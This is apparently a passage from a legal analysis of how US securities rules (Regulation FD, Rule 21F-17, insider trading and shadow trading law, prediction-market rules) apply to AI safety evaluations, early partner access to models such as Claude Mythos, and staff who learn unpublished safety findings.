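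The company's earlier statements are the bigger problem. If its system card listed a 2% miss rate and the evaluator shows that the figure was wrong when published, the company generally has to correct a material error. The company will often have read the evaluator's report before publication, as OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows. If an executive repeats the 2% figure to investors after reading the draft, the draft becomes evidence that the executive knew the figure was wrong.

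The company has no general duty to correct an evaluator's mistake unless the mistake is attributable to the company. Evaluators do make mistakes, and some admit it. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. The researchers acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. If the company disputes a finding, its reply is a statement to investors like any other, and it should not attack a small error to imply that the whole report is wrong.

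A company can also become responsible for a report it did not write. The 2000 release mentions two theories under which companies have faced liability for analysts' reports. "Entanglement" means that the company was closely involved in preparing the report, and "adoption" means that it endorsed the report afterwards. Entanglement is hard to prove, because an evaluator that keeps editorial control probably remains the only legal maker of its report. A developer has less protection if it rewrites the conclusions or distributes a favourable report to investors as proof of safety. It runs a similar risk if it redacts only the evidence for an unfavourable conclusion and then relies on the rest of the report.

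The evaluator's timetable for publication also matters. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including severe weaknesses such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request, where notice is likely to reduce harm. Transluce puts most of the flaws it finds, such as a model behaving unreliably, in a separate category, so a developer should not assume that it will get the same notice for all of them.

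During the repair period, the developer and the evaluator both hold information that the public lacks, and neither should trade on it. Once the evaluator publishes, the finding is no longer confidential, so Nasdaq's allowance for delay no longer applies. A listed developer should agree with the evaluator beforehand on the day and hour of publication, preferably outside trading hours. It can then release its own account at the same time and give Nasdaq the required notice.

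### Confidentiality agreements and reports to the SEC

Confidentiality agreements solve most Regulation FD problems, but a company may not use them to keep people from contacting the SEC. Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011, bars any action to "impede an individual from communicating" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main exception protects some legally privileged information.

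The words "no person" also cover private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that required departing employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards. An award is 10% to 30% of the money collected when the resulting penalties exceed $1 million.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, fining the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of no one the statement had silenced. In 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid $18 million over agreements with its clients, so the rule also protects people who have never worked for the company.

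If an embedded evaluator discovers that a system card is materially false and the company refuses to correct it, the evaluator may report that to the SEC despite any confidentiality agreement. Publishing the same finding on a blog could still be a breach of contract. A careful developer states in every evaluation agreement that nothing in it prevents reports to the SEC.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon does not qualify unless it also describes such a violation, such as the company telling investors that its safeguards block this when its own tests show otherwise. The rule gives a researcher no right to take the same evidence to CAISI, METR or a newspaper.

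In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements had illegally discouraged reports to regulators. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that month that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

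The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to Mowshowitz, all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

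Both accounts describe a dispute over how the researchers shared information, but they disagree about whether the sharing was misconduct or ordinary safety work. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the messages. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, particularly since Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.

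Regulation FD would not have forbidden the researchers' contacts with METR, even if OpenAI had been listed. The rule does not cover disclosures to METR or disclosures by researchers who do not deal with investors. A listed developer that disciplined staff for such contacts could rely on its confidentiality policies, but would struggle to justify the discipline under the SEC's disclosure rules.

Rule 21F-17 would apply if OpenAI had tried to stop the three researchers from contacting the SEC, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Neither side has publicly described anything like that. The rule does not prevent an employer from restricting what its staff tell an outside evaluator, so on the known facts it probably does not apply to the dismissals. It does protect the researchers now if they believe OpenAI misled the investors who bought its shares privately and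 want to tell the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies from being fired for reporting suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, Congress, or a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency. It does not cover reports to METR, and perhaps not reports to CAISI, which neither regulates nor enforces anything. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers employees of private companies such as OpenAI, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A researcher who is fired after raising a concern only with colleagues and an embedded evaluator cannot gain Dodd-Frank protection against that firing by going to the SEC afterwards.

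## Giving partners and investors early access

Commercial partners are a harder case than government testers because many of them own shares in the developer. A cloud provider or chipmaker may have one team testing an unreleased model while another decides how much of the developer's stock to hold.

### Partners that are also shareholders

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Google's stake includes shares from the private sale that accompanied the offering. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to that sale, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*

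These shares carry no vote, but their owners can trade them. Anthropic explained in its registration statement that the shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the owner sells to an outsider. The shares from the private sale are also not covered by the lock-up agreements that bind most earlier holders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Federal resale rules will generally keep the buyers from selling on the open market for about six months, unless Anthropic registers the shares sooner.

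Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports. What it learns privately about Claude therefore comes mostly through business dealings. According to Lichtenberg, sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the three companies can see part of its sales before other investors do. Anthropic's prospectus described them as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

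The SEC reasoned that a company need not normally expect government officials who own its shares to trade, and it said the same of the staff of suppliers and strategic partners. This reasoning suits an Amazon engineer with a few Anthropic shares. It is weaker when the partner itself owns 13% of the company, and weaker still when the partner is deciding whether to buy more. Under an agreement reached in March 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, could buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's offering. Alphabet had yet to make that choice when Google's staff were using an unreleased Claude model in the spring.

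The SEC's reasoning also applies only to people who are covered recipients because they own shares. Other recipients are covered whether or not anyone expects them to trade. Under the current text, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, these include investment managers that filed Form 13F for the latest quarter. Companies file this list of their holdings if they control at least $100 million of listed shares. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia have all filed it because of their stakes in other companies, and the rule has no exception for companies whose main business is selling chips or cloud services.

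Regulation FD also covers brokers and dealers and anyone "associated" with them, which under the 1934 Act includes companies that control them or are under common control with them. A bank that owns a broker-dealer is therefore a covered recipient even if it wants the developer's model only to protect its own computers.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from general sale and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was concerned the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

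Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They were to use it for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. The partners agreed to share lessons with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The announcement included no terms on confidentiality or on trading shares.

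Many partners had already used Mythos for several weeks by then, so they knew how well it worked before outsiders did. Part of the news was already public, because Fortune had revealed in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos and thought it posed security risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

The partners also learned of unpatched flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published details only of those that developers had already patched. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not changed its description.

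### If Anthropic had been listed

Anthropic was private in April, so Regulation FD did not apply. If it had been listed, it would have had to consider who was speaking, what they disclosed, and to whom.

Engineers may have set up the partners' access, but executives must have approved a programme with $100 million of free usage, so the disclosure would have counted as the company's.

Information about the model was probably material, because Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on new models. Investors might have cared as much about the decision not to sell this one widely as about its abilities. After the March report, they would have known that the model existed, but they could not have tried it.

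Most details of the software flaws are information about the companies that make the software. Regulation FD would not have restricted Anthropic from passing on a weakness in Apple's operating system, because that is information about Apple. The rule would have applied to Apple if it described the weakness to the other partners.

| Launch partner | Relevant link in April 2026 | Covered recipient? |
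|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Owns a broker-dealer | Yes, even if it owned no shares |
| Amazon, Google, Nvidia | Anthropic investors that have filed Form 13F | Yes, if they filed for the latest quarter |
| Microsoft | Agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic | If it was foreseeable that it would trade |
| Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Little or no known stake | Only if they filed Form 13F or were shareholders likely to trade |
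| Linux Foundation | Nonprofit | No |

Because Anthropic gave out access deliberately, it would have had to publish the material facts when the first covered recipient got them, several weeks before it did, unless an exclusion applied. An express confidentiality agreement with each partner would have removed that duty. Anthropic probably had such agreements, because companies seldom share an unreleased product without one.

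In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that gives security professionals access to its most capable models, including future ones. Anthropic is now listed, so it must comply with Regulation FD when it tells those members anything material about a model before release.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Written confidentiality terms are the most important safeguard, because they satisfy Regulation FD on their own. According to SEC staff guidance (2010), the recipient need not also promise not to trade. A promise only to obey securities law is not enough, because the recipient must expressly agree to keep the information confidential.

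The drawback is delay, especially in a project with more than 50 organisations, some of which may rely on volunteers. Strict terms can also stop a partner from warning a customer whose systems have the same flaw. The agreement should therefore let partners pass on a repair and the information a customer needs to install it, without describing the model that found the problem.

An agreement not to trade goes further than the rule requires. A partner that promises secrecy and then trades already risks an insider-trading case, but a trading ban sets clear dates and gives the developer a contract to enforce. It would restrict the largest shareholders most. If Amazon always has access to unreleased Claude models, it may never be able to sell its shares safely. It might refuse early access to stay free to sell, and its security staff would then lose their head start. A ban that ends once the developer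 publishes the information is easier to accept.

A partner that separates its security staff from its investment arm can let the staff review confidential safety information while the arm keeps trading. Under Rule 10b5-1, an organisation can defend a trade by showing that the person who decided on it did not know the information, and that the organisation had reasonable policies to prevent misuse.

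At JPMorganChase, for example, security staff could use Mythos from the spring, and the investment bank, J.P. Morgan, helped manage Anthropic's share offering in November, as Anthropic announced. The bank's analysts and traders may also follow Anthropic. Banks have kept such groups apart for decades, but the barrier is weaker at a technology company, where the same executives may oversee both security and investments. If Mythos finds a dangerous flaw in Google's browser, the security team has to be able to tell the chief executive, who should then stay out of decisions about Google's stake in Anthropic until the information is public. A small software company may not have enough people to separate the two roles.

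Such a barrier also does not stop a partner's own AI developers from learning about a competitor's model. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud providers might gain insights that help their competing products. The contract has to address that risk separately.

When a developer only needs to warn a partner about a flaw, the easiest safeguard is to limit what it shares. The partner needs to know the flaw, the systems it affects and the repair, but usually not the developer's release dates, prices or sales. However, a partner that does not know when a similar model will go on general sale cannot judge how fast it must work. The limits also do little once a partner has the model itself, because the partner can learn what the model can do by using it.

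### Warnings between rival developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a way to warn one another. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying advances in capability. Members Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic.

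A warning about a new jailbreak rarely causes difficulty, since most jailbreaks are immaterial, but news of an advance in capability is riskier. If Anthropic told other members that an unreleased model could now help with a dangerous task, it might also be telling three shareholders that the model was unusually strong or that its release would be late. Antitrust law gives rivals a separate reason not to exchange launch dates and prices.

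Anthropic can normally warn OpenAI without difficulty, because OpenAI is not known to own Anthropic shares. Anthropic needs to take more care when it gives the same warning to Google, which is a shareholder.

A company can give an urgent warning without waiting for a written confidentiality agreement, because the SEC accepts an oral one. Suppose Anthropic's engineers discover on a Saturday night that one prompt defeats the safeguards of both Claude and Google's Gemini. They can phone Google's security team, ask it to keep the call confidential, wait for a clear yes, and then describe the prompt. Someone should record the time and the answer. The engineers would not need to ask if the Forum's members had a standing agreement that expressly covered such calls.

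### Private briefings for investors

Executives take a greater risk when they speak to investors, because analysts and fund managers ask about matters the developer has not yet published. WGCU reports that Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, requested $5 billion of shares in the offering. A fund seeking an investment that large will want to know whether the next model is on schedule.

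On a private call, an executive may discuss published test results, explain how the company runs its tests, and correct an analyst's mistake about a fact in the public record. But the executive may not disclose a material nonpublic result, even through coded hints.

Privately confirming a public forecast can also reveal new information. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will release its next model in June, and it tests the model's safety in May. If the finance chief privately tells a fund in late May that the company is "still comfortable with" June, the fund can infer that the tests have gone well enough. The SEC's staff treats that phrase as confirming the forecast, and a confirmation in late May may be material even if one soon after the announcement would not have been.

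| Question on a private call | Risky answer | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model still ship in June? | "Nothing has changed" | "We gave that date in January and are not updating it" |
| Has it passed its sabotage tests? | "No surprises so far" | "We will publish the results with the model" |
| Is the last model's weakness fixed? | "You needn't worry about that" | "Our latest public update is on the website" |

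According to the SEC's staff, an executive who decides during a private meeting to reveal a result has still disclosed it intentionally, so the company must publish it at the same time. Inviting a journalist does not make the meeting public.

The simplest solution is to publish the results first in a Form 8-K. As soon as the filing is available on EDGAR, executives can discuss the results in private. The company can also give proper notice and present them on a webcast that anyone can join. SEC staff consider several days' notice reasonable for a regular quarterly call and accept less when events are urgent.

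Directors may also speak privately with shareholders. SEC staff suggests agreeing on the topics beforehand or having a company lawyer attend. An investor who signs a confidentiality agreement can receive nonpublic information, but a fund that does so normally has to stop trading the shares until the information is public, and many funds prefer not to receive it.

### Who learns last

Giving partners early access under confidentiality agreements meets the legal test but is still unfair to other shareholders. Some of the world's largest companies tried Mythos weeks before the public learned what it could do, and several of them were Anthropic's investors. Those other shareholders usually can't see the contracts and have to trust that the partners kept their promises. Regulation FD was meant to stop "a privileged few," in the SEC's words, from gaining an informational edge, but it lets a company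 choose who hears first as long as they agree to keep the information confidential.

Early access can also give partners a commercial advantage that securities law does not address, since a company that repairs its products early may win customers from a competitor that Anthropic did not select. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said in November that these investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

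Defenders need time to make repairs, which is a strong reason to tell partners about unrepaired flaws first. Mythos found a 27-year-old weakness in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Publishing the weakness before it was repaired would have shown attackers how to exploit it while most users had no way to protect themselves. Shareholders would have gained little from the technical details.

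Defenders' need for time is a weaker reason to withhold the model's existence, the list of partners and the terms of access. Anthropic could have announced all three when the first partner received the model, while still withholding every flaw. An early announcement might have prompted attackers to hurry, which is a fair reason for a short delay. But the news got out in March, and for the next few weeks only the partners could check the press reports against the model itself.

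## Preventing trading on unpublished safety information

Partners, evaluators and government testers usually promise to keep an unpublished finding confidential. The promise satisfies Regulation FD, but it does not guarantee that no one will trade. Insider trading law applies to each person who knows the finding. Congress never defined the offence in general terms, so judges derived a definition from Rule 10b-5's ban on fraud. Whether a person may trade therefore depends mostly on whom they would deceive by trading.

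### The duty to disclose or abstain

A person who owes a company's shareholders a duty of trust, and knows something material that they don't, must either make it public or not trade. Lawyers call this "disclose or abstain". An employee has no authority to publish the company's secrets, so for almost everyone the rule means not trading. A company can disclose, which is how Anthropic's co-founders could sell in the November offering. The prospectus announced the sales and set out the company's risks. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, then each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German news report.

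The best-known early insider trading case involved a test result. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and its geologists saw signs of an unusually rich deposit of copper and zinc. The company kept quiet while it bought the surrounding land, and over the next five months some of its managers and geologists bought shares. They later argued that a single drill hole proved nothing. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1968 and treated their own purchases as evidence that the result was important. One director had placed an order minutes after the announcement, and the court also held that insiders must wait until the news has had time to reach the public.

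A red-team researcher who sold shares after one alarming test run would have trouble defending the sale by calling the run inconclusive. Saying that the money was for a house would not help either, because under Rule 10b5-1 a trade is "on the basis of" information if the trader was aware of it at the time.

### Insiders, tips and stolen secrets

Vincent Chiarella worked for a printing company that produced takeover documents. The documents left out the names of the target companies, but he worked them out, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980. It reasoned that silence is fraud only if the trader has a duty to speak, and that Chiarella had no such duty because he had no relationship with the people who sold him the shares. Directors and employees do have such a relationship with their own company's shareholders, so they break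 the law when they trade its shares on material nonpublic information.

Jun Ying, an insider in that sense, was the chief information officer of a US business unit of Equifax. In late July 2017 Equifax discovered that hackers had broken into its systems, and later found that they had taken the personal data of more than 140 million people. It told some of the staff working on the response that they were helping an unnamed client. On Friday 25 August Ying texted a colleague, "Sounds bad. We may be the one breached." The following Monday he looked up how a 2015 breach had affected the share price of Experian, a competitor. He then exercised all his available stock options and sold the shares for more than $950,000.

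Equifax announced the breach on 7 September, and its shares fell nearly 14% the next day. By selling before the announcement, Ying had avoided a loss of more than $117,000. He pleaded guilty, and in June 2019 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison, fined him $55,000 and ordered him to pay back that amount. Nobody had told Ying about the breach before he sold; he had guessed. An engineer at an AI company who sees a launch meeting disappear from the calendar and twenty colleagues move to urgent repairs could similarly guess that there is a safety problem, and would take the same legal risk by trading on that guess.

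Insiders can also break the law by tipping others. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, which sold life insurance, told the securities analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was inventing policies. Dirks investigated, failed to persuade the Wall Street Journal to publish the story, and told clients, who sold more than $16 million of shares. The SEC censured him. The Supreme Court reversed the censure in 1983, holding that a tip is unlawful only if the insider breaches a duty for a personal benefit and the recipient knows or should know of the breach. Dirks was not liable because the former officer had wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from the tip.

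The tipper's benefit need not be money. In Salman, the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2016 that giving secrets to a relative or friend who trades on them is like trading and then handing over the profits. A Citigroup banker had given tips to his brother, who passed them to Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage. Salman and a trading partner made more than $1.5 million. A safety researcher who tells a sister at a hedge fund about a dangerous model probably becomes an illegal tipper. A researcher who warns a journalist does not, although the employer may still sue over the leak.

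The remaining route to liability, the misappropriation theory, covers people who owe no duty to a company's shareholders. James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, planned a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that he had defrauded the firm and its client by secretly using information they had entrusted to him. A person who tells the source of the information about the planned trade deceives nobody and so does not violate Rule 10b-5.

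Rule 10b5-2, which the SEC adopted in 2000, lists relationships that create the necessary duty. They include an agreement to keep information confidential, a history of sharing confidences, and most exchanges between spouses, parents, children and siblings. Courts have not settled whether a promise of secrecy alone is enough. In 2004 the investor Mark Cuban sold his stake in the search company Mamma.com after its chief executive told him in confidence about a coming share sale, avoiding a loss of about $750,000. A trial judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009, reasoning that agreeing to keep information secret does not amount to agreeing not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without deciding that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. Developers should therefore have outsiders promise both to keep information secret and not to trade on it.

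### People who see safety findings first

| Person | Whom the person would deceive by trading the developer's shares | Main source of the duty | Where a case could be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team researcher | The developer's shareholders | Employment | The researcher may not have known that the result could delay a release |
| Safety executive | The developer's shareholders | Employment and office | Few places, since the executive also knows the release plans |
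| Contractor | The shareholders or the developer | The contract | A subcontractor may have signed nothing |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | Confidentiality agreement | The agreement may not mention trading |
| Government tester | The government and the public, and perhaps the developer | Federal statute, for US officials | A tip requires proof of a personal benefit |

A safety executive whom the company treats as an executive officer must also report trades in its shares within two business days and hand over any profit from buying and selling them within a six-month period.

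The law sometimes treats contractors as insiders. In a footnote to Dirks, the Supreme Court wrote that lawyers, accountants and consultants who receive information to work for a company can take on the same duty as its employees. Stephen Buyer, a former Indiana congressman, was a consultant to T-Mobile when he bought shares in Sprint before the two companies' merger became public, and a jury convicted him in 2023. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC To End Insider Trading Case Against Pardoned Ex-Rep* that the SEC abandoned its civil case two months after President Trump pardoned him. A presidential pardon does not cover civil liability, so the SEC could have continued the case.

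The embedded evaluators at Anthropic may not own its shares, but they could still trade shares in its suppliers, customers and rivals, or bet on its next release. Auditors have the same kind of access to their clients' confidential information. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an alleged misuse of such access on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events.

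A criminal conviction for insider trading can bring up to 20 years in prison. The SEC can also seek a civil penalty of up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided, and it can make the trader give up the profit. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency need not prove that investors lost money before making a trader give up profits, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). A developer can also face a penalty if it knew an employee was likely to trade illegally or recklessly ignored the signs.

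### Government officials

The STOCK Act of 2012 made clear that federal officials can be guilty of insider trading. It declares that members of Congress, their staff and executive branch employees owe a duty of trust to the government and the public over material nonpublic information they get through their work. A CAISI scientist who sold a developer's shares after seeing a bad, unpublished test result would breach that duty. The Act does not cover staff of the UK AISI, but a scientist there who promised the developer confidentiality and then traded its shares in New York on the result could be liable for misappropriation.

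Drug regulation shows how valuable early knowledge of an official decision can be. *SEC Says Md. Woman Illegally Traded On FDA Approval Info* (Price, 2026) reports an SEC complaint alleging that a Maryland resident traded on an insider's tip before the FDA refused to approve a depression treatment from Sage Therapeutics in 2023. Sage's shares then lost more than half their value.

A long case about Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, has made tips from officials harder to prosecute. David Blaszczak, a former official at the agency that runs Medicare, got its plans to change payment rates from an employee there and passed them to a hedge fund, which traded on them. In 2018 a jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary insider trading, for which the judge had required proof of a personal benefit, but convicted them under other statutes, including wire fraud, which covers schemes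 to obtain property.

An appeals court in New York upheld those convictions in 2019. The Supreme Court then ruled that a regulatory decision is not property, in a case about New Jersey officials who closed lanes to a bridge. In 2021 it told the appeals court to reconsider Blaszczak. In December 2022 the appeals court decided 2–1 that the agency's unpublished plans were not property either, and reversed the fraud convictions.

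The law probably protects an unpublished test result better than a planned Medicare rate. CAISI's findings about a model draw on the developer's confidential information, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a business's confidential information is its property. A government decision to restrict a model's release looks more like the planned Medicare rate, so prosecutors would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and prove that the official who leaked the decision personally benefited.

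### Findings that move other companies' shares

A safety finding may matter more to another company's investors than to the developer's own. Matthew Panuwat's case is the main authority on whether someone may use unpublished news about one company to trade in another. In August 2016 Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug maker Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Within minutes he bought call options in Incyte, another cancer drug company. Call options gain value when the share price rises. Incyte had no part in the deal, but its shares rose about 8% on the news and he made about $107,000.

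Shearman's *SEC v. Panuwat* describes the case as the SEC's first under the "shadow trading" theory. A jury in San Francisco found Panuwat liable on 5 April 2024, and in September the judge fined him $321,000, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The law firm Patterson Belknap notes that the fine was three times his profit.

The SEC argued that Panuwat had misappropriated Medivation's information. According to the law firm Proskauer, his duty came from Medivation's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, and the general duty of trust that comes with receiving an employer's confidential information. The judge did not require proof that Panuwat knew his employer prohibited the trades. Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* quotes him as writing that such a requirement would "largely defeat the purpose"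 of the duty.

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 11 June 2026, and no ruling has appeared. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that the judges seemed divided. Much of the hearing concerned Medivation's policy, which banned trading in the shares of "another publicly traded company, including" its significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that Incyte fell into none of its categories. Judge Lawrence VanDyke seemed to agree, calling the SEC's reading a "stretch". He also asked whether a written policy should override an employee's general duty to an employer. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat. Akin thinks the most he is likely to win is a new trial. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal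 appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos is a natural test of the theory. In late March 2026, a fault in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft blog post that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Investors worried that the model would reduce demand for security software. Shares in seven security companies fell between 5% and 11% (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Tenable was among the worst hit, down 8.3% by mid-afternoon London time (Hargreaves Lansdown, *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*). An exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity shares fell about 4% and recovered within days (TradingPedia, *UBS Flags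 Cybersecurity Pullback as Entry Point Despite AI Attack Fears*, 2026).

Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* compares the shares' falls in March with their rises on 7 April, when Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in Project Glasswing. Software and security shares dropped again two days later, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes the sell-off to the same announcement. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the sector's recovery by late May its best rally on record.

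| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Report of the leaked draft | Down 7% | Down 6% |
| 7 April | Both companies named as partners | Up 6.2% | Up nearly 5% |
| 9 April | Renewed worry about what Mythos can do | Down 7% | Not reported |

CrowdStrike's shares fell another 7% on 4 June, this time after its own forecasts disappointed investors, even though Mythos had raised demand for security software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026).

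Suppose an engineer who had tested Mythos bet against CrowdStrike in mid-March and closed the position after the leak. Anthropic was private then, but a misappropriation case can be brought even if the source of the information is not listed. How far CrowdStrike's shares fell after the leak would help the SEC show that the information was material to the company. The engineer could answer that nobody knew which way the shares would move, and someone who placed the same bet on 6 April would have lost 6% the next day. A jury would probably give this argument little weight, because information can be important to investors even when its effect is hard to predict.

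Whether the engineer owed Anthropic a duty not to trade CrowdStrike's shares is a harder question. CrowdStrike was a partner, so a policy like Medivation's would cover its shares even on Panuwat's reading. Tenable was not a named partner, so whether the policy covered its shares would depend on the question now before the Ninth Circuit. A developer can avoid that dispute with a policy that bans trading any security on the basis of the developer's confidential information and lists no examples.

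The shadow trading theory is unnecessary for some information from a model like Mythos. If an engineer sells a listed company's shares short knowing that the model found a serious unrepaired flaw in the company's main product, the information is about the company whose shares the engineer is trading, as O'Hagan's was about Pillsbury.

Independent researchers have more freedom to trade. In August 2016 the security firm MedSec gave the investment firm Muddy Waters its findings about weaknesses in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings, and the shares fell about 5% that day. This was not insider trading, because MedSec had found the weaknesses itself and owed St. Jude no duty. By the same reasoning, a hobbyist who breaks a public chatbot's safeguards can usually bet against the developer's shares, provided the hobbyist's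 claims are true. Someone who joins the developer's bug bounty programme and accepts its confidentiality terms may lose that freedom.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and AI releases are a popular subject. A contract on whether a company will launch a model before the end of March might be worth 80 cents when most traders expect the launch, and nothing if a failed safety test delays it past that date. A researcher who knows the test result could buy the opposite side without trading the company's shares. Private companies such as OpenAI have no listed shares, but their staff can bet on these contracts.

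The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, closely modeled its Rule 180.1 on Rule 10b-5. Rule 180.1 prohibits trading on information obtained by fraud or in breach of a duty, so it relies mainly on the misappropriation theory here. Mondaq's *Betting On Trouble* describes it as a ban on trading event contracts using nonpublic information, which is a little too broad, because commodity traders have always used private knowledge of their own business, as a farmer does when hedging a poor harvest.

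In April 2026 prosecutors charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Mondaq reports that he allegedly made about $409,000 from a $33,000 stake. A week after the charges, the Senate banned its members and staff from trading on prediction markets.

The first cases about a company's commercial secrets followed on 27 May, involving a Google software engineer. According to BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, the engineer used an internal tool to see who would top Google's list of the most searched people of 2025. He allegedly staked about $2.75 million on 25 outcomes and made more than $1.2 million. Polymarket accounts don't require identification, but their trades appear on a public ledger. An outsider noticed that one account had been right 22 times out of 23, and investigators traced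 the payments. The engineer is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering.

Nobody has brought charges over a bet on AI safety results, but OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Advance knowledge of a release date is at least as easy to exploit as advance knowledge of a list of popular searches. Kotlarsky, Lipson and Reeves (2026), in *How Drug Trial Prediction Markets Pose Insider Trading Risks*, describe a similar problem in drug trials, where a small group knows the result before everyone else.

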